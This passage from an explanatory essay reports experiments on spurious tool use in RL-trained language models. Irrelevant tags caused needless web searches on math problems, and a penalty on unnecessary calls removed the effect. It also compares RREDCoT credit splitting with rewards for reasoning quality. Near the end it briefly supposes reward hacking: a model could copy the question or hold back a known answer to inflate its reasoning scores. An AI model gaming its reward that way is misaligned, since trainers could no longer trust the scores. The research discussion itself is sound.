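Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately created a related problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, for which a web search helps, and half were math problems, for which the model could run Python code. In each run, they added an irrelevant tag to the factual questions only. One tag looked like a label from a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between markers. After training, they gave the model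 new math problems with and without the tag.

| Tag | Search rate on harder math problems (DeepMath), with and without tag | Search rate on school math problems (GSM8K), with and without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Reference label | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| Answer markers | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The tags changed the search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points. They changed it by less than half a point in the untrained model and by less than 2 points in a model trained without tags. The searches sometimes lowered accuracy. On the school problems, the model trained with the answer markers got 81.6 percent right when the markers were present and 93.4 percent when they were absent.

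A learned cue explains this better than accidental reinforcement of searching. Searches earned reward during training because they helped with factual questions, and the tag reliably marked those questions. Unlike the blue light that changed some pigeons' pecking, which had no connection with food, the tag predicted when a search would be useful. It became misleading only when the researchers put it on math problems, which the model had never seen with a tag. Still, the model had learned to rely on the tag, although a search's usefulness depended on the question, and nothing in the training data separated the two.

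Results with a weaker connection support this reading. Using the answer markers, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged questions that were factual. At 80 percent, the tag still raised the search rate by 11.7 points on the harder problems and 8.4 on the school problems. At 70 percent, the effect disappeared. With only one run at each level, the exact threshold is uncertain.

In the opposite arrangement, tags that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, accompanied the math problems. These tags hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions, which was never more than 1.4 points above that of a model trained without tags. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had not learned the math task well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while its accuracy on math problems stayed between 45 and 50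 percent. If using Python doesn't bring more reward, the model has little reason to associate Python with a tag.

The programming tags might also have been weak cues in general, so the researchers put them on the factual questions, which the model did learn, and put the search-related tags on the math problems. The programming tags then raised the search rate on math problems by at most 3.5 points, and the search-related tags produced no meaningful increase in Python use. A tag therefore seemed to affect tool use only if the model was learning to use the tool well and the tag's meaning suited the tool. The second condition suggests that existing tendencies played a role, because the model must have learned from earlier text that a web index is related to searching.

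The role of competence is less certain than the role of meaning. The experiment compared only one tool the model had learned well, search, with one it had learned poorly, Python, and the two differ in other ways. Training was also short, with 30 steps of 64 questions covering the 1,000 questions only about twice. A more direct test would be to continue training until the model had learned to benefit from Python, then test the programming tags again.

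### Paying for the parts

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by penalizing unnecessary tool calls. They had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge from the question and the call whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. A correct answer added 1 to the reward and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5, so two needless searches cancelled out a correct answer. With this penalty, the tags changed the search rate on math problems by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems did not fall.

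The formula adds the penalties to the reward for the whole answer, so under GRPO every token in the answer would still share the same credit. The penalties help because GRPO compares answers within a group. When two answers are correct but one includes a pointless search, the penalty gives the answer without the search a higher reward instead of an equal one, so training favors it.

It is not entirely clear how the penalty worked, though. Tags never appeared on math problems in the main training runs, so the penalty can't have directly taught the model to ignore tags on those problems. It may have discouraged unnecessary searches on factual questions, or made the model more reluctant to search at all. Yang and colleagues report results for this reward only on math problems, where searching is no use. The search rate and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the model still searched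 when it was useful.

Other methods divide the credit within an answer. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning into segments and estimates how much closer each one brings the model to a known solution. As a simplified example, suppose the chance of a correct answer starts at 20 percent, stays there after an opening phrase, rises to 80 percent after the key step and stays there after a final remark. The key step then gets all the credit, however often the opening phrase and final remark appear in correct answers.

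This method directly targets misplaced credit, and in Ielanskyi and colleagues' main comparison it beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, accuracy rose from 69 percent before training to 91 percent, compared with 85 percent under GRPO. GRPO did slightly better on the 2025 problems. The method needed a reference solution for each problem and 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as GRPO. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether useless text became less common.

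Yu and colleagues instead rewarded the quality of the reasoning by adding a model's CIR or SR score to its reward for the correct answer. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The SR reward could have taught models to copy the question into their reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the scores still rose. Similarly, a model could raise its CIR score by holding back an answer it already knows until the end of its reasoning.

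Finer-grained rewards would not have helped with the tags in the same way. Searching on a tagged factual question brought the model closer to the answer, so the search would have been rewarded even if credit had been divided perfectly. To learn that the tag is irrelevant, the model needs tagged questions for which searching doesn't help. The effect disappeared when 30 percent of the tagged questions were of that kind. A judge that scores every step or call can also add its own bias to the reward. If it scores useful searches as unnecessary, the model will learn to avoid them.
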